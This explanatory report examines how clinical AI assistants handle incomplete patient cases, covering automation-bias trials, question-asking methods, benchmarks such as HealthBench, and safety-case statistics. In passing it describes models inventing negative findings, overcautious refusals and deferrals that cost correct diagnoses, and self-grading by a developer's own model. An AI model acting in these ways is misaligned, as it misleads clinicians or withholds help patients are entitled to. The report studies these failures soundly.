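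Bad advice is harder to catch when the case is incomplete. If a clinician forgets to ask about pregnancy, the note will not mention it, and a model given only the note may not mention it either. The model's output then appears to support the clinician's assessment, although nobody has checked whether the patient is pregnant. An invented negative finding, such as a statement that a patient was not dehydrated, is even more misleading because it makes an unchecked fact look settled.

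When a tool normally warns of problems, clinicians can also take the absence of a warning as approval. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following incorrect advice from failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. Penda's tool displays a green check mark when it finds nothing wrong. Among visits where the final diagnosis signal was green, the physicians rating the notes found a diagnostic error in 20.5%, and among those where the final treatment signal was green, they found a treatment error in 33.6%. Errors were much more common in visits marked red, so the signals were informative, but a green mark was a weak reason to stop checking.

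### Experiments with wrong advice

Clinic records cannot show what a clinician would have done without the model. Researchers can find out more by deliberately giving some doctors wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, compared flawed with error-free advice among doctors who had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. *Automation bias* is excessive reliance on an automated system.

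According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the control group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group exposed to flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The exposed group's accuracy in choosing the leading diagnosis was also 18.3 points lower. The newsletter attributes the drop to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to AI advice. The trial therefore measures the effect of errors in the advice and does not show that doctors would do better without a model.

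A doctor can also agree with a wrong suggestion because they made the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini produced suggestions in every consultation but showed them to the doctor in only some.

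When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. Most of the agreement therefore came from doctors making the same error independently, and the remaining 17-point difference was not statistically significant. The 58% figure from Penda's first tool calls for the same caution, since some of those clinicians would have made the same mistakes without it.

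The assistant also helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer. The cases were deliberately difficult, the unaided doctors could not look anything up, and some authors worked for the company that makes the assistant.

### Good advice that doctors leave out

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. For two cases they had no AI tools, for two they could chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any resource. The physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, on a measure that gave more weight to errors that could cause severe harm.

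Yet the physicians with AI help still scored below leading models working alone. In cases where they used GPT-5.4, they exchanged only 1.8 messages with it on average, and they often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both their own answers and GPT-5.4's, because each included things the other missed.

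*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the same pattern in a 2024 trial. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

These results do not establish that patients would be safer without a doctor involved. NOHARM gives higher scores to plans that list every necessary action, which suits a model better than a busy doctor. A clinician had also already chosen which facts to record, as with the triage notes in the Science study, so the models did not have to question or examine anyone.

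### Who gains and who is misled

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The improvement shrank markedly when the model's answers were biased.

Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, had 36 Nigerian doctors, nurses and community health workers answer patients' questions, first alone and then with ChatGPT-3.5. A panel of clinicians rated the assisted answers higher on every measure, with some of the largest gains in completeness. The improvement was particularly large among the community health workers. The model was already old, and because everyone answered unaided first, practice may account for some of the gain. The study still suggests that models, which can omit things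 themselves, can also help clinicians fill in what they leave out.

The community health workers also reported disagreeing with ChatGPT less than the doctors and nurses did. This could be harmful when ChatGPT is wrong, because people with less training may also find it harder to spot its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment that measured this in radiologists reading mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct at first, but nearly a third of the later ones were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a language model, and the share that were wrong was far higher than the share of unsafe warnings at Penda, but even the most experienced radiologists, with the image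 in front of them, missed more than half of the mistakes.

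## Can models be made to ask or to hand over the case?

A supervising clinician can easily miss that a question was never asked. Researchers have therefore also tried to make models ask the missing questions or hand the case to someone who will. Their methods include adding a line to the prompt, training the model differently, and changing the product built around it. Most of the evidence comes from simulated patients. The main exception is a clinic study of a Google system in which a doctor watched every chat.

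### Telling a model that it may ask

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to ask for missing information. Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MEDIQ* by turning exam questions into conversations between two programs, each run by a language model. The "patient" holds the full record as a list of single facts and answers each question with the relevant ones. The "expert" starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, plus a multiple-choice question about the case. It may ask for more information before choosing an answer.

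Without explicit permission to ask, the models always answered at once. When the prompt let them either ask or answer, their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they answered at once from the same few facts. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 on the larger of the two question sets.

| What GPT-3.5 had to work with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question and answer options only | 36.7% |
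| Age, sex and complaint, answering at once | 45.6% |
| The same facts, with permission to ask | 42.2% |
| The same facts, with the best confidence check | 50.2% |
| The whole record | 55.8% |

These models are old, and not all of them showed the drop. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, did better when it was allowed to ask.

In most cases the models asked nothing even when they could. When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated itself or requested facts that the record did not contain. Li and colleagues deleted the repeated questions and rewrote the rest of the conversation as a paragraph. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points, which put it above its level without questions. GPT-3.5 had therefore obtained useful facts but used them poorly when they were presented as a dialogue. Needless questions take the patient's time and can also make the model's final answer worse.

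### Checking confidence before answering

A separate check before each reply worked better. The model rated on a five-point scale how confident it was that it could answer reliably. It could answer only if the rating was above a set level, and otherwise had to ask a question. In the most accurate version, the model wrote out its reasons before each rating, and the program averaged three ratings.

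For GPT-3.5, this check more than made up for the loss and closed about half of the gap to its score with the whole record. Li and colleagues report a 22.3% gain over simply allowing the model to ask, slightly more than the scores in the table imply. They searched for the cutoff that gave the best results, so one fixed in advance might do less well. The smallest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, still performed poorly.

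Having models write out their reasons improved the content of their questions more than the timing. In one case the model noted that the patient had listed current medicines but had not mentioned liver disease or allergies. It then asked about yellowing skin, abdominal pain and dark urine.

Like any rule based on confidence alone, this check ignores the stakes.

### Planning the next question

A planner chooses what to ask as well as when to stop. Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, built one around Llama 3.3 70B. It repeats four steps:

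1. The model lists five candidate diagnoses and gives each a confidence score.
2. It writes several questions. Most of them set the leading diagnosis against one of the others, and one looks for a condition that is not yet on the list.
3. For each question, the model redoes its list twice, once supposing that the answer supports the diagnosis in question and once that it counts against it. The program then picks the question that promises to reduce the uncertainty most.
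4. After the patient answers, the program updates the scores by Bayes' rule. Each diagnosis's new score is proportional to its old score multiplied by the probability of that answer if the patient had that disease.

MedClarify stops after ten questions, or earlier if one diagnosis is far enough ahead.

The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each diagnosis. It is zero when one diagnosis is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The expected gain from a question is

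gain = H(now) − ½ × [H(if yes) + H(if no)]

This gain makes up half of a question's score. The other half is higher for questions whose two possible answers point to different branches of medicine, and for questions that keep several diagnoses open.

In an example with invented numbers, the woman with stomach pain has a 50% chance of a stomach bug, 25% of appendicitis and 25% of an ectopic pregnancy. The entropy is 1.5 bits. By MedClarify's formula, a question that settled whether she had a stomach bug would gain 1.0 bit, and one that settled whether she had an ectopic pregnancy would gain 1.04 bits, so the ectopic pregnancy question would score higher on this part of the score.

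However, the formula treats yes and no as equally likely, but the chance of an ectopic pregnancy is only 25%. With the correct weights, that question gains 0.81 bits and the stomach-bug question scores higher. The formula happens to favor the safer question here, but it doesn't account for danger. If constipation replaced the ectopic pregnancy, every number would stay the same. The value of a question, as defined earlier, depends on the harm that its answer could prevent, which entropy doesn't measure.

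In one of the paper's examples, a 50-year-old man has had severe lower chest pain for an hour. After ten questions each, simple questioning leads to a wrong diagnosis of a heart problem, while MedClarify correctly identifies acute pancreatitis. But severe chest pain that has lasted an hour is reason enough to get emergency help, whatever he might answer.

### How much the planner helped

Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 cases. When they hid one kind of information at a time, accuracy fell by 19.8 points without laboratory results, 16.6 without scans and 7.2 without symptoms. They then hid everything except the patient's basic details and main symptom. The error rates below follow from the accuracies and differences they report.

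| Information and method | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Full description, answering at once | about 55% |
| Main symptom, answering at once | about 84% |
| Main symptom, simple questions | about 63% |
| Main symptom, MedClarify's questions | about 57% |

Missing facts raised the error rate by about 29 percentage points, and MedClarify's questions lowered it by about 27. The paper calls this both a 48% and a 32% cut in errors. The 32% figure is correct, because the error rate was 84% before the questions and 27 is about 32% of 84. The 48% figure appears to come from dividing by the error rate that remained afterward.

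Most of the improvement came from asking questions at all, and the planner accounted for only 5.7 points. The planner may add less to stronger models. With GPT-5.1 in place of Llama, it raised accuracy on one set of 129 cases from 48.1% to 50.4%, or about three more correct answers.

The test also suits a clinician's assistant better than a chatbot for the public. The simulated patient had the full record and could report blood test or scan results, which a person at home usually cannot do. Missing results of this kind did the most damage.

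*INFOGATHERER* (2026), published a month later, represents doubt differently, using Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows belief to be assigned to a group of diagnoses without dividing it among them. If a textbook passage links a cough and sore throat to "flu or COVID", a system that uses ordinary probabilities has to divide its belief between the two, although the passage gives no basis for doing so. InfoGatherer can assign 60% of its belief to the pair and the other 40% to a wider group that also includes allergy. The program first asks questions that break up such broad groups, then questions that separate the remaining diagnoses. It answers once a diagnosis reaches 85%, and abstains if none has after 15 turns.

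The table compares it with other methods on medical exam questions. Each cell gives the share of correct answers and, in brackets, the average number of turns.

| Method | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Model simply chooses to ask or answer | 41.6% (2.1) | 39.2% (1.8) |
| MediQ's confidence check | 59.1% (10.7) | 56.4% (9.9) |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, an earlier planner | 63.8% (7.6) | 59.5% (8.3) |
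| InfoGatherer with ordinary probabilities | 67.5% (8.3) | 64.2% (8.0) |
| InfoGatherer | 69.3% (7.4) | 68.1% (7.1) |

Planning worked better than the confidence check and needed fewer questions. The unusual mathematics contributed only two to four points. Success rose to 74.6% when a model wrote the reference text instead, so the textbooks were not essential either.

This success rate counts both abstentions and wrong diagnoses as failures, although a patient would much rather have an abstention. Some of the questions are also poor tests of how models handle missing facts. For example, one is about the normal pressures in the right side of the heart, which are the same for every patient.

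### Training models to ask better questions

Planners leave the model itself unchanged, whereas Li, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, trained two small Llama models with a method called ALFA. They had a larger Llama model rewrite follow-up questions that people had asked patients on a Reddit medical forum. It made each question better or worse in one respect at a time: clarity, focus, ease of answering, medical accuracy, relevance to the diagnosis, or not steering the patient toward one diagnosis. They then used preference training on these pairs to make the small models favor the better version.

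The trained models replaced the question-writer in MediQ's expert. On 302 new multiple-choice questions, ALFA cut the larger model's errors from 27.5% to 11.9%, a relative reduction of 56.6%. Training that model only to imitate the human questions cut errors to 14.9%, so imitation accounted for most of its improvement. For the smaller model, imitation cut errors from 26.5% to 21.0%, and ALFA cut them to 12.3%.

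ALFA trained the models in what to ask, not in whether to ask, so it does not show that training can overcome their tendency to answer immediately. Ordinary training data and the way responses are judged may encourage that tendency.

The experiment also shows why it is risky to judge questions by how good they look. GPT-4o preferred one trained variant's questions to the original model's 98% of the time, and human experts also strongly preferred them. Yet diagnoses based on those questions were right 84.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a variant whose questions were preferred only 65% of the time. The difference is only about seven cases. Li and colleagues suggest that one cause is that the simulated patient knew only what the forum's users had originally drawn out, so a better question could go unanswered.

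### How HealthBench scores a request for context

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, gives models credit for asking for missing information. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, it contains 5,000 realistic conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries. For each conversation, doctors listed what a good reply should and should not contain and assigned points to each item. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks which items a reply meets, and the score is the share of available points earned. When a message lacks an important fact, the list can include asking for it.

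Such a request earns only part of the score. Suppose the list for the woman with stomach pain gave 8 points for asking about pregnancy, 6 for naming warning signs and 6 for safe advice on painkillers. A model could earn 60% with a careful general answer, without asking her anything. The test also ends after the model's reply, so the model gets the points for asking a question whether or not it would have used the answer well.

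An average score can also hide poor replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey, reports that HealthBench scores had doubled within a year but that models still did not reliably ask for context or handle emergencies. Worst-case performance was a third lower than the average.

Developers now mostly report a newer version, HealthBench Professional. About a third of its examples come from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses, and it deliberately includes extra hard conversations, according to Becker's (*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). In April 2026, physicians' replies, written with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which suggests that the product around a model can matter as much as a new model.

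In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave these scores for newer models:

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

These are totals, so they do not show which model asks for missing facts most reliably. The Fable 5.1 score includes responses from Opus 5, which OpenAI substituted where Anthropic's service refused a request. Small differences deserve little weight. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company revised the model's HealthBench results on 22 September to correct a misconfiguration.

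The June physicians' comparison, in which GPT-5.5 Instant did well at seeking context, is more direct evidence about asking for missing information. OpenAI says that the panel reviewed 3,500 replies and that the physicians who wrote replies had unlimited time and could search the web.

OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as filling in routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome. That is the right principle, but OpenAI is describing everyday tasks, and the hard part in medicine is telling which gaps are routine.

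### When models write and mark the tests

OpenAI created HealthBench, uses physicians' feedback to improve its models, and uses another of its models to grade the replies. GPT-5.4 graded the replies for HealthBench Professional, including Claude's. A model trained toward the same idea of a good reply as the grading model could score higher without becoming safer. This overlap does not prove that the scores favor OpenAI, and the company has compared GPT-4.1's grading on the original HealthBench with doctors' judgments.

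The research systems depend on models even more. GPT-3.5 played the patient in MediQ. OpenAI's o1 wrote the questions for ALFA's test, although two human experts checked them, and GPT-4o compared the questions that the models asked. In MedClarify, language models played the doctor, the patient and the examiner.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patient gives clear answers where a real one might be vague or contradictory. In the Oxford study, simulated patients did much better than real people with the same scenarios. The improvements in these experiments are therefore good evidence about which method produces better questions, but weak evidence about how many patients would benefit.

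### Building the handover into the product

A company can also design a product so that every case reaches a clinician. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried this at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) runs on Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, with no extra medical training. The software around the model keeps a running summary of the patient, a differential diagnosis and a list of missing information. It takes the model through fixed phases, so that AMIE takes a history and reads its summary back for correction before it suggests any diagnosis. The patient sees a doctor or nurse practitioner within five days, and that clinician receives the transcript and a summary.

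A hundred patients completed a chat, and the analysis covers the 98 who then attended their appointment. A doctor watched each chat live through screen sharing and was to stop it if the patient asked to end it, or if there was serious distress, potential for clinical harm, or an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others. No doctor stopped a chat.

This result is encouraging, but with only 100 chats the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also relatively low-risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out a need for emergency care and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. None went on to emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE would recognize someone who needed it.

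Even so, two patients raised concerns during the chat that the study was meant to exclude, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. The reason for the visit in their records did not match what they wanted to discuss. A product that relies on the stated complaint to screen out risky cases will miss some of them.

The supervising doctors also stepped in three times without stopping the chat. In the first case, a doctor asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. In the second, a doctor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and in the third, a doctor corrected a date. The first two interventions supplied a missing question and a clear warning, which are what an assistant most needs to provide when a case is incomplete.

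AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who did not know the source rated its differential diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as those of the clinic's staff, but rated the staff's plans as more practical and cost-effective. The comparison is hard to interpret because the staff could examine the patient, read the medical record and usually read AMIE's chat as well. The study also had no comparison group of patients who had an ordinary visit, so it cannot show whether AMIE made care safer.

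Brodeur and colleagues also found that AMIE's internal confidence rose as the chat went on but did not predict whether the diagnosis was right. A rule that let AMIE stop asking questions once it was confident enough would therefore have been a poor safeguard.

A handover also works only if someone reads it. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the clinic's staff said they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary before the visit. Other designs involve clinicians sooner. The health company Alan requires a doctor to rate each of its chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. An earlier simulated version of AMIE only took the history, and its diagnosis and plan went to the supervising doctor.

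### What asking and handing over cost

Asking questions takes time, especially when the method for choosing them is sophisticated. MedClarify runs the model about ten extra times to choose each question, and it asked nine questions per case on average. AMIE became so slow after 50 chats that the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its older patients often needed longer because they typed slowly or had many medicines to list. A doctor also supervised each chat live from start to finish, which would be impossible for a service with millions of users.

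Unlike simulated patients, who always answer, real users can leave before the questions end. In the invented headache example, if people who left stayed at home, asking one question would still be better than sending everyone to hospital as long as fewer than about 44% of users left. If 5% of the remaining users left at each question, one question would stay well below that limit, but ten would lose 40% of users and nearly all of the advantage. Including a warning in the same message as the first question would protect some of those who leave.

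Patients were willing to answer AMIE's questions, and in interviews many praised how detailed they were. But these patients were paid at least $25, had an upcoming appointment and knew that a doctor was watching. People who use a chatbot on their own may have less patience for detailed questions.

A refusal can also do harm. Outside clinic hours, a worried person told to see a doctor may have to wait until morning, and might instead ask another chatbot that answers more readily, or give up. None of these experiments followed people after a refusal, so the size of this harm is unknown.

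Deferral can also reduce the number of correct diagnoses. When Yang and Wu gave Qwen the options to ask or defer, it made two fewer wrong diagnoses but 27 fewer correct ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis does more than 13 times as much harm as withholding a correct one. This could be true for a suspected brain bleed if a clinician is available immediately, but hardly for a common cold.

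## What must an assurance case for a clinical assistant show?

No remedy tested so far removes the risk of a dangerous general answer, so anyone who offers an assistant to patients has to justify the remaining risk. Engineers in other industries do this with an *assurance case* (often called a safety case), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a British defense standard that ties the argument to "a specific application in a specific operating environment".

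*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts, and the argument explains why those facts support the claim. "The assistant is safe" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that, of the adults who report new abdominal pain in a particular clinic's app and need emergency care, the assistant tells fewer than 1 in 1,000 to stay at home.

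Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and high-rise housing followed after their own disasters. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the operator must show how it meets that goal. Habli and colleagues favor this approach but acknowledge that critics see no robust evidence that it works. They also warn that it can become mere paperwork, a danger that a review highlighted after Britain's air force lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

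### Tracing requirements back to harm

The "BIG argument" (balanced, integrated and grounded) links several smaller arguments. An ethical argument covers who benefits and who bears the risk. A system argument covers the whole product, including the people who run it, and depends on arguments about the AI models inside it. Each requirement on a model should trace back to a harm someone could suffer.

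Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a model that chose doses of a drug for patients with sepsis, for whom a sudden change of dose can be dangerous. The model recommended a large jump in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. After the researchers penalized such jumps in training, the share fell to 8%.

Another of their examples, a satellite that detects wildfires, shows why requirements should come in pairs. The system must identify 95% of the active fires it images and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. A system could meet one of these targets without being useful, by sounding the alarm constantly or never sounding it. A clinical assistant likewise needs limits on both missed emergencies and needless referrals.

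Aftab's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, which Habli supervised, applies these ideas to programs that talk with patients. Aftab sorts the sources of failure into software, hardware, users and environment. Software might mishear the blood pressure drug benazepril as Benadryl, an allergy medicine. A battery might die during first-aid instructions, or background noise might garble a patient's speech. A patient might hold back a sensitive fact, and a tired supervisor might approve a bad decision. Aftab treats users and their surroundings as causes of failure rather than failures themselves, so if a patient omits something and the product cannot cope, the product is at fault.

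The method has five phases: classify possible failures, identify and rate hazards, derive safety requirements, build the argument, and check the result with tests and expert interviews. Aftab's main case study is an automated caller that hospitals in Britain's National Health Service use after cataract surgery. It asks about redness, severe pain, disturbed vision, new floaters and flashing lights, then decides whether the patient should return for a review.

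Aftab looked for hazards by asking what would happen if each flow of information in the system were missing, early, late or wrong. In workshops, the developers and clinicians rated each hazard's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two. Failing to refer a patient who needed it scored 8 (severity 4, likelihood 2), which is "undesirable" on the health service's scale. A needless referral scored 4, which is acceptable.

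One resulting requirement is that the caller's language software recognize at least 90% of critical replies, such as a report of severe pain. It could still miss one in ten, so the argument depends on other safeguards. The caller reads the symptoms back to the patient, and two people review calls in which the software was uncertain, plus a routine sample. A confident mistake outside that sample will go uncorrected unless the patient notices it in the read-back. Workshop participants gave the low likelihood score based on how they judged these safeguards, not on a measured rate of missed referrals.

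Only three people, one technical and two clinical, evaluated the finished safety case, and no patients did. The software also predates large language models and uses separate components. Still, its design avoids much of the problem with incomplete cases, because it asks every patient about every symptom on the list and doesn't have to detect which one the patient left out.

### A worked example

Suppose a group of clinics offers its adult patients a chat assistant for new abdominal pain. The assistant can recommend home care, an appointment or emergency care, and a nurse is on duty whenever it is running. The hazard is that the assistant gives reassuring advice while a fact that could make the case an emergency is unknown. This is a hazard even when the advice turns out to be right, as it usually will.

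The clinics' doctors first list the facts the assistant must establish, such as a possible pregnancy, fainting, where and how suddenly the pain began, fever, black stools and current medicines. Because no list can cover every remote possibility, the clinics must argue both that the assistant establishes every listed fact before it reassures anyone and that emergencies the list would not reveal are rare enough to accept. Aftab's safety case includes a similar argument that the five cataract symptoms are the right ones.

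| Cause of the hazard | Safety requirement | Evidence | What would defeat the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient leaves out a fact | Interface: ask every patient about each listed fact, and accept "I don't know" | Trials with real users | Patients tap "no" without reading the question |
| The model assumes the fact or stops asking | Model: give no home-care advice while a listed fact is unknown | Tests with one fact hidden at a time | The model reassures indirectly, for instance by calling the pain "probably a stomach bug" |
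| The model misreads an answer | Interface: show the patient a summary to correct | Tests with vague and contradictory messages | Patients approve the summary without checking it |
| The patient leaves before the questions end | Interface: put emergency warning signs in the first message. Staff: phone anyone who leaves early | Dropout rates and call records | The patient doesn't pick up |
| The nurse overlooks a case the assistant hands over | Staff: respond within ten minutes, with the unknown facts at the top of the screen | Response times and drills with planted cases | Several urgent cases arrive together |

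*CareGuardAI* (2026) describes the first cause, noting that patients often omit how severe their symptoms are or what illnesses they have had. It uses separate, smaller models to screen the patient's message and evaluate the main model's reply. But if the message never mentions pregnancy, the checking models may overlook it too. Ordinary software that blocks home-care advice until every item on a checklist is filled in would be easier to verify. Habli and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for drones, in which a monitor limits the commands an AI component can send to the propellers, so less of the safety argument depends on the AI.

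The safeguards' miss rates can be multiplied together only if their misses are independent. If the questions, the model and the nurse each missed one emergency in ten independently, only 1 in 1,000 would get past all three. But a woman who doesn't know she is pregnant may give the same wrong answer to the form, the model and the nurse. If 1% of emergencies involve a wrong answer that nobody checks, the assistant will miss about 1% of emergencies, however good the other safeguards are.

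Safety engineers call such a problem a *defeater*, meaning anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard record for each one, based on gaps they found in 46 papers. A shortened card for the pregnancy question might read:

- **Claim:** Asking about pregnancy reveals whether an ectopic pregnancy is possible.
- **Defeater:** The patient is pregnant and does not know it.
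- **Found by:** An emergency doctor who reviewed version 1.2 before release.
- **Response:** Ask for the date of her last period. If it is late, unusual or uncertain, treat pregnancy as unknown and arrange a test the same day.
- **Remaining risk:** She may mistake bleeding from the ectopic pregnancy for a period.
- **Look again if:** The assistant misses an ectopic pregnancy, or anyone changes the question or the model.

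Gohar and colleagues have tried the format on only two engineering examples and have not studied whether it helps reviewers. The format would at least require a clinic to state the remaining risk when it crosses out a known weakness.

### Measuring the hazard

The central measure in this argument should be the rate of wrong decisions on incomplete cases, broken down by severity. For the most serious errors, it is

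missed-emergency rate = emergencies told to stay at home / all incomplete cases in which the missing fact made the case an emergency

The clinics would calculate a similar rate for patients who need to be seen the same day. They would also report how many patients the assistant sent to hospital needlessly and how many of its questions could not have changed the advice.

Overall accuracy can point the wrong way, as this invented comparison of two assistants on 1,000 incomplete cases shows.

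| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies told to stay at home (out of 50) | 20 | 1 |
| Other patients sent to hospital needlessly (out of 950) | 10 | 79 |
| Correct advice overall | 97% | 92% |

Assistant A is more accurate, but Assistant B does less harm if a missed emergency is more than about four times as bad as a needless visit.

Lucky guesses can also hide the hazard. To expose them, testers can pair each opening message with two versions of the facts it leaves out. In one version, the woman with stomach pain had her period on time, and in the other, her period is two weeks late. An assistant that gives unconditional advice without asking cannot tell the two cases apart, so it will be wrong in one of them.

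Licensing exams do not measure any of this, because their questions normally include the facts needed to answer them. Even on complete questions, accuracy is a poor guide to safety. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 multiple-choice radiology questions on which clinicians had labeled the unsafe and high-risk options. How a model was deployed, including what reference material it received, explained more of the variation in safety than its model family did. The serious errors were also concentrated in a small subset of questions, so an average would tend to hide them. Clinics should therefore test the finished product, with its own instructions and interface, and not rely on results for the underlying model.

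Grading the severity of errors takes expert judgment. In the NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each possible action and counted an error as severe only if all three agreed. This rule prevents one alarmist rater from inflating the count, but it also lowers the count, so an assurance case should state its rule. Tests must also vary the wording of cases, because all the models in NOHARM did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice.

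### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the assistant passes every test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In the Boston clinic study, doctors stopped none of 100 chats, so the upper bound on the rate of stopped chats was about 3/100, or 3%.

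| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about 60 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

Showing that an assistant's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test cases if there are no failures, 4,700 if there is one, and 6,300 if there are two. An assistant that only just meets the target will usually fail the 3,000-case test. Even one with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. Developers therefore need either an assistant much safer than the target requires or many more test cases.

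To measure the missed-emergency rate, all 3,000 tests have to involve emergencies. If 2% of the clinics' patients with abdominal pain need emergency care, 3,000 ordinary conversations with them would include only about 60 emergencies. Handling all 60 correctly would show only that the assistant misses fewer than 1 in 20.

The tests must also be independent, and variants of one vignette are not. If a model doesn't know that a certain combination of symptoms is dangerous, it will probably fail whether the patient is a man or a woman. Statisticians often approximate the effective number of tests as

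N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of responses, m is the number of variants per vignette, and ρ runs from 0, when variants pass or fail independently, to 1, when they always pass or fail together. With 100 vignettes in 30 variants each and ρ = 0.5, 3,000 responses are worth only about 194 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1.5%. If there are no failures at all, the results cannot reveal ρ, because every response is the same. The cautious choice is to count each vignette once.

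The ChatGPT Health study shows how much the upper bound on a failure rate depends on the number of independent tests. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in all 128 responses. If those responses were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2.3%. But they covered only four medical problems, and counting them as four independent tests raises the bound to 53%. The test is good evidence that ChatGPT Health recognized those four emergencies, but very weak evidence about others.

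Repeated runs of the same case can reveal errors that an assistant makes only occasionally. If it gives dangerous advice on a case one time in 20, a single run will probably miss the problem, and testers need about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Current models' answers do vary from run to run, as the July 2026 test of respiratory questions showed. A sensible plan would be to run thousands of different cases once or twice each and repeat the most dangerous ones many times.

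All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble the ones the assistant will handle in use. A bound of 1 in 1,000 from tidy, well-spelled cases is weak evidence of how the assistant will perform when a frightened patient is typing on a phone.

### Tests with real people

Simulated patients are useful for finding failures. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) varied simulated patients' medical details, language and behavior to test a program that helps people choose an antidepressant. It found performance risks that fixed lists of questions miss, though this finding covers only that product. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) used 256 hostile scenarios built partly on a list of 21 clinical safety risks. Some simulated patients hid a crisis behind a harmless complaint, and others invented symptoms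 or put emotional pressure on the model. The model still failed some of these tests after training in simulation.

A simulation can supply a defeater for the argument, but it is a poor basis for the claimed failure rate, since simulated patients in the Oxford study did much better than real people. Volunteers who act out cases are a better basis. Paying them need not be the main obstacle, since 3,000 people would cost less than £7,000 at the £2.25 that each Oxford participant received. Having doctors write and check thousands of different emergencies would be much harder. The Oxford study had only ten scenarios, and thousands more volunteers acting out the same ten would provide a lot of evidence about how people communicate but little about other illnesses.

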